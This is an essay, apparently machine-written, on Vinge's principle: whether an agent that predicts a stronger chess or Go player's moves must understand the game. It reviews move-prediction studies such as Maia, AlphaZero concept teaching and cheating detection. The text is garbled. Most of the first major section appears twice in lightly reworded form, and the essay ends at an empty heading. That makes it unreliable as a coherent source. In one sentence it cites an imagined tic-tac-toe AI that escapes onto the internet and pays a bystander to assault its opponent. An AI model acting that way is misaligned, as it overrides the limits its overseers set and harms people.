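# Does predicting a very capable agent's actions require understanding the domain?

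## The argument and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

People may credit someone who correctly predicts an expert's actions with some of the expert's knowledge. Whether they should is an old kind of question about minds, and it has become a practical one now that computer models learn to predict what skilled people do. A short argument about chess is a common introduction to the question. It involves a *target agent*, whose actions somebody is trying to predict and who is more capable in the domain than an ordinary predictor, and a *predictor*, the person or system making the prediction.

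The standard example of an agent to predict is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a club player knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position. The player could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But club players are much worse than Deep Blue, so it seems that they cannot know its moves. If nobody can play at Deep Blue's level without understanding chess, it also seems to follow that whoever can predict Deep Blue understands chess.

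People draw incompatible conclusions from this reasoning, so it helps to know where it came from and what it was meant to cover.

### From science fiction to chess computers

The idea started with a story that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, could not write. In *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987, he recalled that he had never written the "important" sequel to one of his early stories, which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He had once tried to write something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took some practical advice from this, which was to keep superhuman characters offstage or show them as children or in disguise. He also drew a larger lesson, that extrapolation breaks down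 when it involves an intelligence greater than one's own.

*Vinge's Law*, a page on the former website Arbital, reproduces the passage and gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's rephrasing of Vinge's point. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote many of the site's explanatory articles. In his version, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because to know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart. Authors can cheat a little by planting in an early chapter the tool that the hero will need in a late one, choosing only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. Larry Niven, another science-fiction author, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so a writer can portray someone who thinks faster than the writer does. It is still hard to portray a character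 whose ideas the writer could not reach in any amount of time.

Predicting an agent is harder than writing one in fiction, though, because a novelist only needs moves that look brilliant, while a predictor must identify what the agent will actually do next. Yudkowsky had already moved from fiction to chess in a survey of views about superhuman machines, which appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). The survey lists the "strong claim" of one school of thought, that to know where Deep Blue would play, you must play at Deep Blue's level, and that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is therefore absolutely unpredictable. This conclusion does not follow, because a weak player with no idea what Deep Blue will do next can still be nearly certain that it will win.

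Yudkowsky made this point himself a year later in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), in which Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky, a weak player, would guess the same move for either man in any given position, because he can only look for the best move he can find. He still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn but expects to arrive at the airport.

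Yudkowsky makes the chess argument in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). He wrote that if he could predict exactly where a smarter opponent would move on each turn, he would be at least as good a player, because he could ask where the opponent would move in his position and then move there. He added that exact prediction would take more than the opponent's skill at chess, because the predictor would also have to foresee the opponent's limitations and errors, which is a problem of psychology.

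Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalized this to the claim that, where perfect play is out of reach, a less capable agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable one will do. For example, according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the people who built Deep Blue necessarily gave up the ability to intuit its exact moves when they made a superhuman player, though they still knew that it would try to win. The page uses "Vingean uncertainty" to mean being unsure of the action but confident of the outcome.

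One of the principle's two conditions, the clause about perfect play, excludes games like tic-tac-toe. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" when it is too complicated for an agent of a given intelligence to make perfect decisions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for a human adult who has played a few games, because the adult already knows a best reply to every position and a superintelligent opponent has nothing better to discover. The adult may still be unable to predict the opponent's exact move, because several moves can be equally good, but the choice among them doesn't affect the result.

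In principle, chess is the same kind of game. *Practice makes perfect*, from the online mathematics magazine Plus, explains that chess is finite, has no random element and lets both players see everything, so a perfect game is theoretically possible. In practice nobody can work one out, and Kasparov, looking back after his loss to Deep Blue, was confident that nobody ever would. How rich a game is therefore depends on what the players can compute as well as on the rules. It also depends on whether the players stay within those rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagined a tic-tac-toe machine that goes outside the game humans have mastered by getting itself onto the internet and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent.

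According to the same page, the reverse of the principle does not hold, so failing to predict an agent does not show that the agent is better than you. A program may surprise people because it searches in places where they find it hard to look, and still be the weaker player overall.

The other condition is that the predictor works without machine aid. This matters because a person with such aid can predict moves without understanding them. *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess* (2018), a set of lecture slides, records that chess programs on handheld devices can now beat any champion and that cheating, real and alleged, has been a major problem in the game since 2006. A player who cheats with a phone knows exactly what the program would play but may have no idea why any of the moves are good.

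A reader's comment below Arbital's statement of the principle points out that a person with paper and enough time could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly by carrying out every computation in its program by hand. The commenter grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and concludes that the principle holds for a machine like Deep Blue only under a time limit. That seems to me to fit the purpose of the condition, which has to exclude borrowed computation, whether it is done on a phone or with a pencil.

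## The argument and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

Someone who correctly predicts what an expert will do may seem to have some of the expert's knowledge. Whether they do is a general question about minds, and it has become a practical one now that computer models learn to predict what skilled people do. A short argument about chess is a common way to introduce the question. In the argument, a *predictor*, which can be a person or a system, tries to predict the actions of a *target agent*, who is more capable in the domain than an ordinary predictor.

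The standard example of an agent to predict is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, the club player could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But club players are much worse than Deep Blue, so it seems that they cannot know its moves. If, in addition, nobody can play at Deep Blue's level without understanding chess, then anyone who can predict Deep Blue's moves understands chess.

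People can draw incompatible conclusions from this argument, so it helps to know its origin and intended scope.

### From science fiction to chess computers

The idea started with a story that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, could not write. In *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987, he recalled that he had never written the "important" sequel to one of his early stories, which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He had once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge learned to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. He also drew a larger lesson, that extrapolation breaks down when people try to imagine an intelligence greater than their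 own.

The page *Vinge's Law* on Arbital reproduces the passage. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. On the page, he rephrases Vinge's point as the claim that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Authors can cheat a little by planting in an early chapter the tool the hero will need later, choosing only puzzles the hero can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. Larry Niven, another science-fiction author, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so a writer can portray someone who thinks faster than the writer does. It is still hard to portray a character whose ideas the writer could not reach in any amount of time.

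A novelist only needs moves that look brilliant, though, while a predictor has the harder job of getting the agent's actual next move right. Yudkowsky took the idea from fiction to chess in a survey of views about superhuman machines on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). He lists the "strong claim" of one school of thought, that to know where Deep Blue would play, you must play at Deep Blue's level, and therefore the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. The second half does not follow from the first, because a weak player with no idea what Deep Blue will do next can still be nearly certain that it will win.

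Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) distinguishes predicting an agent's actions from predicting their outcome. In its example, Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky, a weak player, would guess the same move for either man in any given position, because he can only look for the best move he can find. He still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will get there without being able to predict each turn.

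Yudkowsky made the chess argument in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). If he could predict exactly where a smarter opponent would move on each turn, he wrote, he would be at least as good a player, because he could predict where the opponent would move in his position and move there. He added that exact prediction would take more than the opponent's skill at chess, since he would also have to foresee the opponent's limitations and errors, which is a problem of psychology.

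Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalized this to the claim that a less capable agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable one will do where perfect play is out of reach. For example, according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Deep Blue's builders necessarily gave up the ability to intuit its exact moves when they made it a superhuman player, though they still knew that it would try to win. The page uses "Vingean uncertainty" to mean being unsure of the action but confident of the outcome.

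One of the principle's two conditions concerns perfect play, and it excludes games like tic-tac-toe. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" when it is too complicated for perfect decisions at a given level of intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for a human adult who has played a few games, because the adult already knows a best reply to every position and a superintelligent opponent can't find a better one. The adult may still be unable to predict the opponent's exact move, since several moves can be equally good, but the choice among them doesn't affect the result.

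Chess is in principle the same kind of game. *Practice makes perfect*, an article in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, explains that a perfect game is theoretically possible because chess is finite, has no random element and both players can see the whole position. Nobody can work out a perfect game in practice, and Kasparov, looking back after his loss to Deep Blue, was confident that nobody ever would. A game's richness therefore depends on what the players can compute as well as on the rules. It also depends on whether the players stay within the rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagined a tic-tac-toe machine that goes beyond the game humans have mastered by getting itself onto the internet and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent.

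Yudkowsky also warned, in effect, that failing to predict an agent does not show that the agent is better than you. A program may surprise people because it searches where they find it hard to look, and still be the weaker player overall.

The other condition, that the predictor works without machine aid, matters a great deal. *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess* (2018), a set of lecture slides, reports that chess programs on handheld devices can now beat any champion and that cheating, real and alleged, has been a major problem since 2006. A player who cheats with a phone knows exactly what the program would play but may not understand why any of its moves are good.

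A reader's comment below Arbital's statement of the principle describes a slower way to do the same thing. With paper and enough time, a person could carry out every computation in Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict each move exactly. The commenter admits that this would take too long to be feasible, but doubts that the principle applies to a machine like Deep Blue unless there is a time limit. The objection is a good one, because the condition has to exclude borrowed computation, whether it is done on a phone or on paper. It is fairly clear what counts as borrowed when the predictor is human. A trained model is itself a machine, so it is much less clear where its own ability stops and the aid begins.

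### The argument in three premises

To get all the way from prediction to understanding, the argument needs three premises.

1. Whoever can reliably predict the target agent's moves can make them.
2. Whoever makes them is as competent as the target agent.
3. That competence requires understanding.

If all three are true, a reliable predictor understands the domain.

*Competence* here means the ability to act well in a domain, whatever produces it. A chess player who wins by calculation is as competent as one who wins equally often by feel. *Understanding* is harder to define, but as a working definition it is a grasp of what depends on what in a domain, shown by correct answers about what would happen if things were different. For example, someone who understands a queen sacrifice can say whether it would still work if the enemy rook were one square to the left.

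The first two premises are easiest to understand in terms of a *policy*, the rule that gives an agent's action for each situation (and for each goal, if the agent has several). A predictor who is right about every situation knows the agent's whole policy. In chess, following that policy takes no further skill, since anyone can move a piece. But in tennis, you may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve yourself. Two players with the same policy will get the same results against the same opponents, which is the idea behind premise 2.

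The argument depends heavily on what "reliably" means. Yudkowsky's and Arbital's versions are about predicting every move exactly, and a predictor who can do that has the agent's complete policy. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has only nine-tenths of it, and one terrible move in the missing tenth can lose the game. The argument is therefore strongest for perfect predictors, which may not exist, and weaker when applied to real, imperfect ones.

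Vinge's Principle uses only the first two premises, in contrapositive form. The predictor is less competent than the agent, so the predictor cannot know the agent's moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy means precise and consistent prediction, and he allows that people may do better than random guessing.

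The weak point in this proof is the inference that anyone who makes the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent. This is premise 2 with "smart" in place of "competent", and Yampolskiy states it without a condition about machine aid. The cheat with the phone makes all the same decisions as the chess program, but nobody would call the cheat as smart as the program at chess, except in a sense that depends on having the phone.

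The argument before premise 3 does not involve understanding. AISafety.info defines "intelligence" in Vinge's Principle as the capacity to choose actions that achieve one's goals, which is very nearly competence as defined above. Premise 3 adds understanding, and people who use the argument to credit a model with understanding need that premise. Yudkowsky's aside about psychology raises a difficulty for it. If exact prediction requires knowledge of the player as well as the game, a predictor might conceivably do quite well by knowing the player very well and the game rather badly.

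### Three uses of the same reasoning

Suppose a computer model has learned from thousands of a grandmaster's games and, in positions it has never seen, correctly predicts her move far more often than any amateur can.

An engineer concludes that the model understands chess. The engineer reasons that a model that can predict the expert player's moves could also make them, and would then play as well as she does, which nothing can do without understanding chess. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made much the same argument about language models that predict text. The argument is appealing because understanding is harder to measure than accuracy, so it would be convenient if accuracy guaranteed understanding.

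A sceptic has studied how the model works and is convinced that it does not understand chess and has only learned which moves tend to go with which arrangements of pieces. The sceptic accepts all three premises, and so infers that the model cannot be a reliable predictor and that its impressive score must be misleading. Maybe most of the test positions had an obvious move, such as taking back a piece, and the model goes wrong in the handful of positions that decide games. This argument repeats Vinge's Principle, with understanding in place of competence. It also has the merit of being testable, because someone can check the model's predictions in the hard positions.

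Now suppose that a philosopher does look and finds that the model does just as well there, but agrees with the sceptic that it understands nothing. The model is then a reliable predictor without understanding, so at least one of the premises must be false. The example alone does not show which, but having the model play the moves it predicts would narrow it down. If it wins as often as the grandmaster, premises 1 and 2 hold in this case and premise 3 is false. If it plays her moves and still loses, premise 2 is false.

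Deep Blue can itself serve as the philosopher's counterexample. A second copy of the program, with the same hardware and settings, would predict the first about as well as anything could, and would be exactly as strong. After the match with Kasparov, many commentators insisted that the machine did not understand chess positions and merely searched through millions of move sequences. If they were right, competence does not require understanding, and the argument's stock example refutes its third premise. A defender of that premise will answer that searching so well is itself a way of understanding chess, and the two sides could disagree about this even if they agreed about every move Deep Blue made.

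The engineer, the sceptic and the philosopher can use the same argument to reach different conclusions because a valid argument does not oblige anyone to accept its conclusion. The three premises, the claim that the model predicts reliably, and the claim that it does not understand cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which to reject.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person is 90% sure of each premise, 80% sure that the model predicts reliably and 20% sure that it understands, and has so far treated these as independent. The argument rules out the case where all three premises hold and the model predicts reliably without understanding, to which the person had implicitly given a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 47%. They must now remove that case and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. Confidence that the model understands then rises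 from 20% to 37%, which favours the engineer's view. Confidence that it predicts reliably falls from 80% to 63%, which favours the sceptic's, and confidence that all three premises hold falls from 73% to 49%, which favours the philosopher's.

If the person had first tested the model thoroughly and was 99% sure of its reliability, the same calculation would lower that belief only to 98%. The other beliefs would have to change more, with understanding rising to 47% and the three premises together falling to 36%. The figures are only illustrative, but in general, the belief with the best independent support changes least.

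That support has to come from outside the argument, and it is easy to believe one has it when one doesn't. The engineer whose only evidence of understanding is the model's accuracy has assumed the premises without support. The sceptic can also go wrong by calling a position easy because the model got it right, since no result could then count against the sceptic's view. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the model, for instance by how often weaker players miss the move.

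## How accurately weaker players predict stronger ones

Predicting a strong chess player's every move is too strict a standard for real predictors, so researchers usually report a *move-match rate*, the share of positions in which the predicted move is the one the player made. A predictor can also assign a probability to every legal move. Those probabilities should at least be *calibrated*, meaning that moves given a 20% probability are played about 20% of the time.

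A predictor can meet one of these standards and fail another, and calibration is the easiest to meet. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, you are certain to be well calibrated, as Arbital points out, even though you haven't predicted which move it will play. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* raised the same worry about a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Someone who gives heads and tails 50% each is calibrated, because exactly half of the outcomes they rated at 50% happen, but they have missed that the coin almost always lands heads.

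### Routine and decisive positions

The move-match rate has a different weakness: it counts every position equally. In a routine position, several moves are about equally good, so a player who picks the wrong one loses very little, but in a *decisive position*, only one move, or very few, will keep the result.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A game has 40 moves to predict, of which 35 are routine and 5 are decisive. Predictor A matches 70% of both kinds. Predictor B matches 80% of the routine moves but only 20% of the decisive ones. Their overall move-match rates are:

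- A: (0.7 × 35 + 0.7 × 5) / 40 = 70%
- B: (0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5) / 40 = 72.5%

B has the better score. But suppose both play the moves they predict, and one mismatch in a decisive position loses the game. If the matches are independent, A has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting through all five decisive positions, while B has about a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵).

A also does poorly, failing in about five games out of six. A predictor needs to match about 87% of decisive positions to have an even chance of getting through five of them. Neither predictor is close to predicting every move, since A would match all 40 moves in only one game in 1.6 million.

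The figures treat each prediction as independent, which is a simplification. Someone who has worked out a champion's plan may match several decisive moves in a row, while someone who has missed the plan may miss them all. This would make a clean run more likely than calculated for both predictors, but B would still have the higher rate and the worse prospects.

Some decisive positions are easy. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well a range of programs predicted moves in human chess games, and sorted the positions by how much better the best move was than the second best. All the programs predicted more accurately as this gap grew. When there is only one good move, it is often obvious, such as taking back a piece. A predictor could therefore do quite well in decisive positions just by spotting recaptures. The informative positions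 are both decisive and difficult, and weaker players usually go wrong in them.

### RandomBlue

Calibrated probabilities for a stronger player's moves can be much better than a uniform guess and still not capture how well that player chooses moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a calibrated probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If you gave a knight move 30% for Deep Blue, RandomBlue has a 30% chance of playing it, so on any given turn you expect the same thing from both players. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you, and you have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

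Suppose you have narrowed Deep Blue's reply down to two moves and can't tell which is better, so you give each 50%. One wins and the other loses. Deep Blue searches deeply enough to find the winning move and plays it, while RandomBlue picks between the two at random. Your 50% is calibrated for both players, but if this happens five times in a game, Deep Blue finds the winning move all five times, and RandomBlue does so in only one game out of 32.

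Unlike RandomBlue's choice, Deep Blue's depends on which move is good. You don't know which of the two moves wins, but you can predict the result because you know Deep Blue will play the winning one. Your probabilities for the separate moves don't include that knowledge. Vingean uncertainty generally arises when you know an agent's goal and how good it is at achieving it, but can't work out which action will achieve it. Someone with unlimited time to calculate would never have this uncertainty, since they could find the winning move and assign it a probability of 100%.

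You should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move you rated at 2%, the move is probably better than you thought, and you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and your prospects have improved. A page from the Future of Life Institute applies this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, partly because they expected a strong opponent to have more visible territory earlier in the game. The better conclusion was that AlphaGo's moves were worth more than the professionals had thought, or that their own preferred moves were worth less.

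Surprise alone would not justify that conclusion. Another reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* observed that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable from move to move, but you can be fairly confident of winning.

That essay has its own version of RandomBlue, a randomized Kasparov that draws its moves from Yudkowsky's probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote that it would sometimes open with a dreadful pawn move that the real Kasparov would never make. Some readers objected that if he was sure of this, he should have given the move a probability of zero, and the randomized player would never make it either. They are right about moves that a weak player can recognize as terrible. But the randomized player still fails in positions like the one with two plausible moves, where the probabilities are sensible and the weak player can't see which move is good.

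Another reader asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the probabilities for his own moves. The reader was sure the resulting player would be extremely strong, though someone else thought it would still lose games to the real Kasparov because of occasional slips. The randomized player's strength depends on how much the person supplying the probabilities knows. Having a player draw its moves from a predictor's probabilities is therefore a much harder test of the predictor than checking whether the probabilities are calibrated.

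### How often people choose the engine's move

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on detecting cheating in chess, uses something close to RandomBlue. His slides *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* describe a model that starts from a player's rating and gives every legal move a probability. To get margins of error, he imagines rolling a thousand-sided die with the moves painted on it in proportion to their probabilities. He can then check whether a player chose a chess program's top move more often than expected for their rating.

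Chess ratings usually go up when a player wins and down when the player loses. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth tried to measure strength from the quality of a player's moves instead. They judged the moves with chess programs, or *engines*, that searched deeply enough to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide, and tested their formulas on large sets of tournament games by players of varying strength.

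In the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3*, Regan plots several simpler measures against ratings for games from 2010 to 2019. One is how often players chose the engine's first choice. After he corrects for distortions in ratings below 2000, rating accounts for about 99% of the variation in this measure between groups of players (R² = 0.99). Regan thinks a looser count reflects skill best. It includes any of the engine's top three moves, as long as the move is no more than half a pawn worse than its first choice.

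But a measure can track skill closely across large groups and still change little from one level to the next. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525. The strongest version they tested of Stockfish, one of the best chess engines, chose the same move as players rated around 1900 in 41% of positions, and matched players rated around 1100 about five percentage points less often.

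These numbers also show how well people would predict the engine by guessing the moves they would make themselves. A fairly weak amateur would be right more than a third of the time, even though the engine plays far better chess. A player rated 800 points higher, who by the standard formula would score about 99% against that amateur, would match the engine's moves only five percentage points more often. Evidently, a small difference in how often two players find the engine's move can lead to a large difference in their results.

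### Predicting expert Go moves

Researchers had an early chance to compare prediction directly with playing strength in Go. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained neural networks on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go server. For each position, the network received the stones on the board, the rank of the player to move, and some facts that follow from the rules, such as how many stones each move would capture, and had to predict that player's move.

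Their best network matched about 55% of the moves in games it had not seen, compared with 35% to 39% for some of the strongest Go programs of the time. Huang, who held the fairly high rank of 6 dan, scored 52% (±5.8 points) on a random sample of positions, so the gap between him and the network was within the margin of error. A Go board has 361 points, and the expert's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time.

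Maddison and colleagues then had the networks play their top predictions against GnuGo, a traditional Go program, and compared the results with figures for other players.

| Player | Expert moves matched | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| Small 3-layer network | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Aya (a search program) | 38.8% | 6% |
| 8-layer network by Clark and Storkey | 44.4% | 86% |
| Larger 3-layer network | 48.0% | 61.8% |
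| 6-layer network | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 6-dan human | 52% | 100% |
| 12-layer network | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Among networks of the same design, the better predictors also won more games. This did not hold across designs. A network that Clark and Storkey trained independently matched fewer expert moves than the larger 3-layer network but won far more often.

A difference in the networks' inputs may help explain this. Maddison and colleagues' networks received the number of turns since each stone was played, which turned out to be very useful for prediction. Clark and Storkey deliberately left this out because they believed it would make their network play worse. Nobody tested that belief in the 2014 study, and the networks also differed in depth, so the explanation is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because people often respond close to the last stone, and a network that can identify that stone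 can predict their moves better without learning anything about where they ought to play.

### Knowing the player

Predicting ordinary chess players' moves depends on more than skill at chess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the best engines are rather poor at it. They built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one per 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s. They excluded the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), which players have often memorized, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. Versions of Stockfish matched the human move in 33% to 41% of positions. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at best.

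Maia is a set of nine models that use Leela's type of network but were trained on human games. Each model learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band. The models matched between 46% and 53% of human players' moves. Each was most accurate for players rated close to its training band, and less accurate for players rated further above or below it.

A much stronger engine does worse because it looks for the best move, and people often play something else. Limiting how far ahead the engine searches makes it weaker but doesn't help, because its mistakes then differ from people's. Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best predictors of players at almost every level, including quite weak ones. Even Maia's accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search through possible continuations before answering. Presumably the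 search made it favor moves that work over moves that look natural to a person.

The Maia results also cover the case Vinge's Principle is about, where the target is the stronger player. The lowest score for any Maia model across the nine test sets was 46%, when the model of 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated players. So the model of 1100-rated players must have matched at least 46% of the moves of 1900-rated players, while the model trained on those players matched 52.9%. The model of 1100-rated players agreed with the strongest version of Leela in 57% of positions, and the model of 1900-rated players did so in 63%. These figures are only a rough guide to how well a person at either level could predict stronger players, because a model trained on millions of games by weak players isn't equivalent to a weak player.

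In six years, later models have improved only modestly on Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of players' moves in 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. On the same positions, the original Maia models predicted 51.6%, Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and a rival model called Allie predicted 55.9%.

Up to a point, stronger players are easier to predict than weaker ones. *Matilda* (2026) breaks down the accuracy of two of these models by player rating.

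| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Stronger players are probably easier to predict because they make fewer mistakes, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had already found that mistakes are harder to predict than good moves. Vinge's Principle might explain the drop in accuracy for the very best players, but it might also just be that the models had fewer of their games to learn from, since few people are that good.

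Besides chess, a predictor needs to know how strong the players are, because the best prediction depends on their ratings even though the best move doesn't. Maia-2 is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes experiments that vary the rating while keeping the position and the network the same.

Time and history also help predict a player's moves. *Otter* (2026) reports a match rate of 47.6% for a model that sees only the position and 55.2% for the full model, which also uses time and history. Apart from a few details such as the right to castle, earlier moves don't affect which move is objectively best. This information helps because it is evidence about the player, who may be carrying out a plan or running short of time.

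Learning about a particular player seems to help less than one might think. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training Maia-2 on individual players' games raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) also reports a gain of half a percentage point from the straightforward method when there were few games to learn from, but significantly better results from a method that first learned from a set of prototype players. A player can have a personal style that affects only a small share of moves, since many positions leave little room for it.

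### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

All these studies used positions from ordinary games, where much of the accuracy comes from moves that many players would find. A study of AlphaZero, the DeepMind chess program whose design Leela follows, instead used positions in which top players were likely to miss the program's move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues released it as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and then published it in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

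They began by looking for chess ideas inside the program. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible sequences of moves, and at each step its network represents the position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that was stronger along the sequence AlphaZero preferred than along worse ones. In symbols, if z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers at step t of the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ is the list for a worse one, they looked for a list of weights v such that

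v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that v used only a few of the numbers. They called each such v a concept. For plans that worked by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the concepts they found this way could have been useless or already familiar to humans. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions better and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

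In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes the pressure off the king, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

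Four of the world's top grandmasters were given 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then tried further puzzles. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the later puzzles than in the first ones. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against usual human principles.

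In the journal version, Schut and colleagues write only that the results "suggest an improvement". This caution is sensible with four players and so few puzzles. Even if a grandmaster had 24 puzzles before the teaching and 24 after, luck alone could easily change the score by ten percentage points.

If the improvement is real, the grandmasters must have learned something general from the examples, since a move memorized from one position is of little use in a different one. They may have understood new chess ideas, which is the more obvious explanation, or only learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. A player who notices that the answer is often a quiet regrouping move will start to guess such moves and score better without knowing why they work. The study can't easily separate the two explanations, because AlphaZero's move was also the correct answer. A further test could change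 a position slightly so that the quiet move no longer works and ask the grandmasters what they would play, since someone who had grasped the plan would change their answer.

It probably helped that much of AlphaZero's chess is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers recovered many human chess concepts from its network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from human players in where it applies its ideas, because it learned different habits about which ideas suit which positions.

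### Which version of Vinge's Principle survives

None of this evidence contradicts the strict principle that a weaker player cannot predict every move of a stronger one. But that principle is little help in judging real predictors, because none of them comes close to predicting every move. The looser principle that weaker players cannot predict stronger ones at all well is false. A mediocre amateur can match a superhuman engine in more than a third of positions by guessing the moves that look best, and the models predict most strong players more accurately than weak ones.

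The claim that much weaker players can't predict a champion's moves without help holds up for difficult, decisive positions, because a player who could predict them would no longer be much weaker where games are decided. This argument rests mostly on the structure of chess, and there is little direct evidence for it. None of these studies reports how well weaker players predict stronger ones in such positions. The Stockfish figures are consistent with the claim, since a gap in strength that decides nearly every game corresponds to a gap of about five points in the match rate. The AlphaZero puzzles are also consistent with it, since even the best human players seem to have needed teaching to find more of the program's moves.

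The results for Stockfish and Maia also support Yudkowsky's remark that a predictor has to know the player as well as the game. Knowing the player can partly make up for a lack of skill, as when a fan knows a champion's favourite openings. It helps much less in a position where the champion will play whatever works and the fan can't tell what that is.

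## Whether predicting an expert's moves makes one as good as the expert

The argument's first two premises are that anyone who can reliably predict an expert's moves can make them, and that anyone who makes them is as competent as the expert. Together they describe a *copying strategy* of making whatever move you predict the expert would make.

If you can predict an expert's moves exactly, you can play as well as the expert by making the moves you predict. Suppose you copy Deep Blue from the first move. After each of your moves, your opponent faces the position they would have faced against Deep Blue. If they always reply as they would have replied to Deep Blue, the game ends with the same result. Some experts vary their moves at random, but you will do as well as they do on average if you vary yours with the same probabilities.

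The predictions also have to arrive in time, which rules out working through Deep Blue's program by hand.

You also need a prediction for every position you reach. An exact copier only reaches positions the expert would have reached too, but real copiers make mistakes, which can lead to positions the expert would have avoided. Say you have learned to copy a grandmaster from her published games, in which she always moves her king to safety early. If you forget to do this, you need to know how she would defend a king stuck in the centre, but those games contain no examples of it.

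### How mistakes compound

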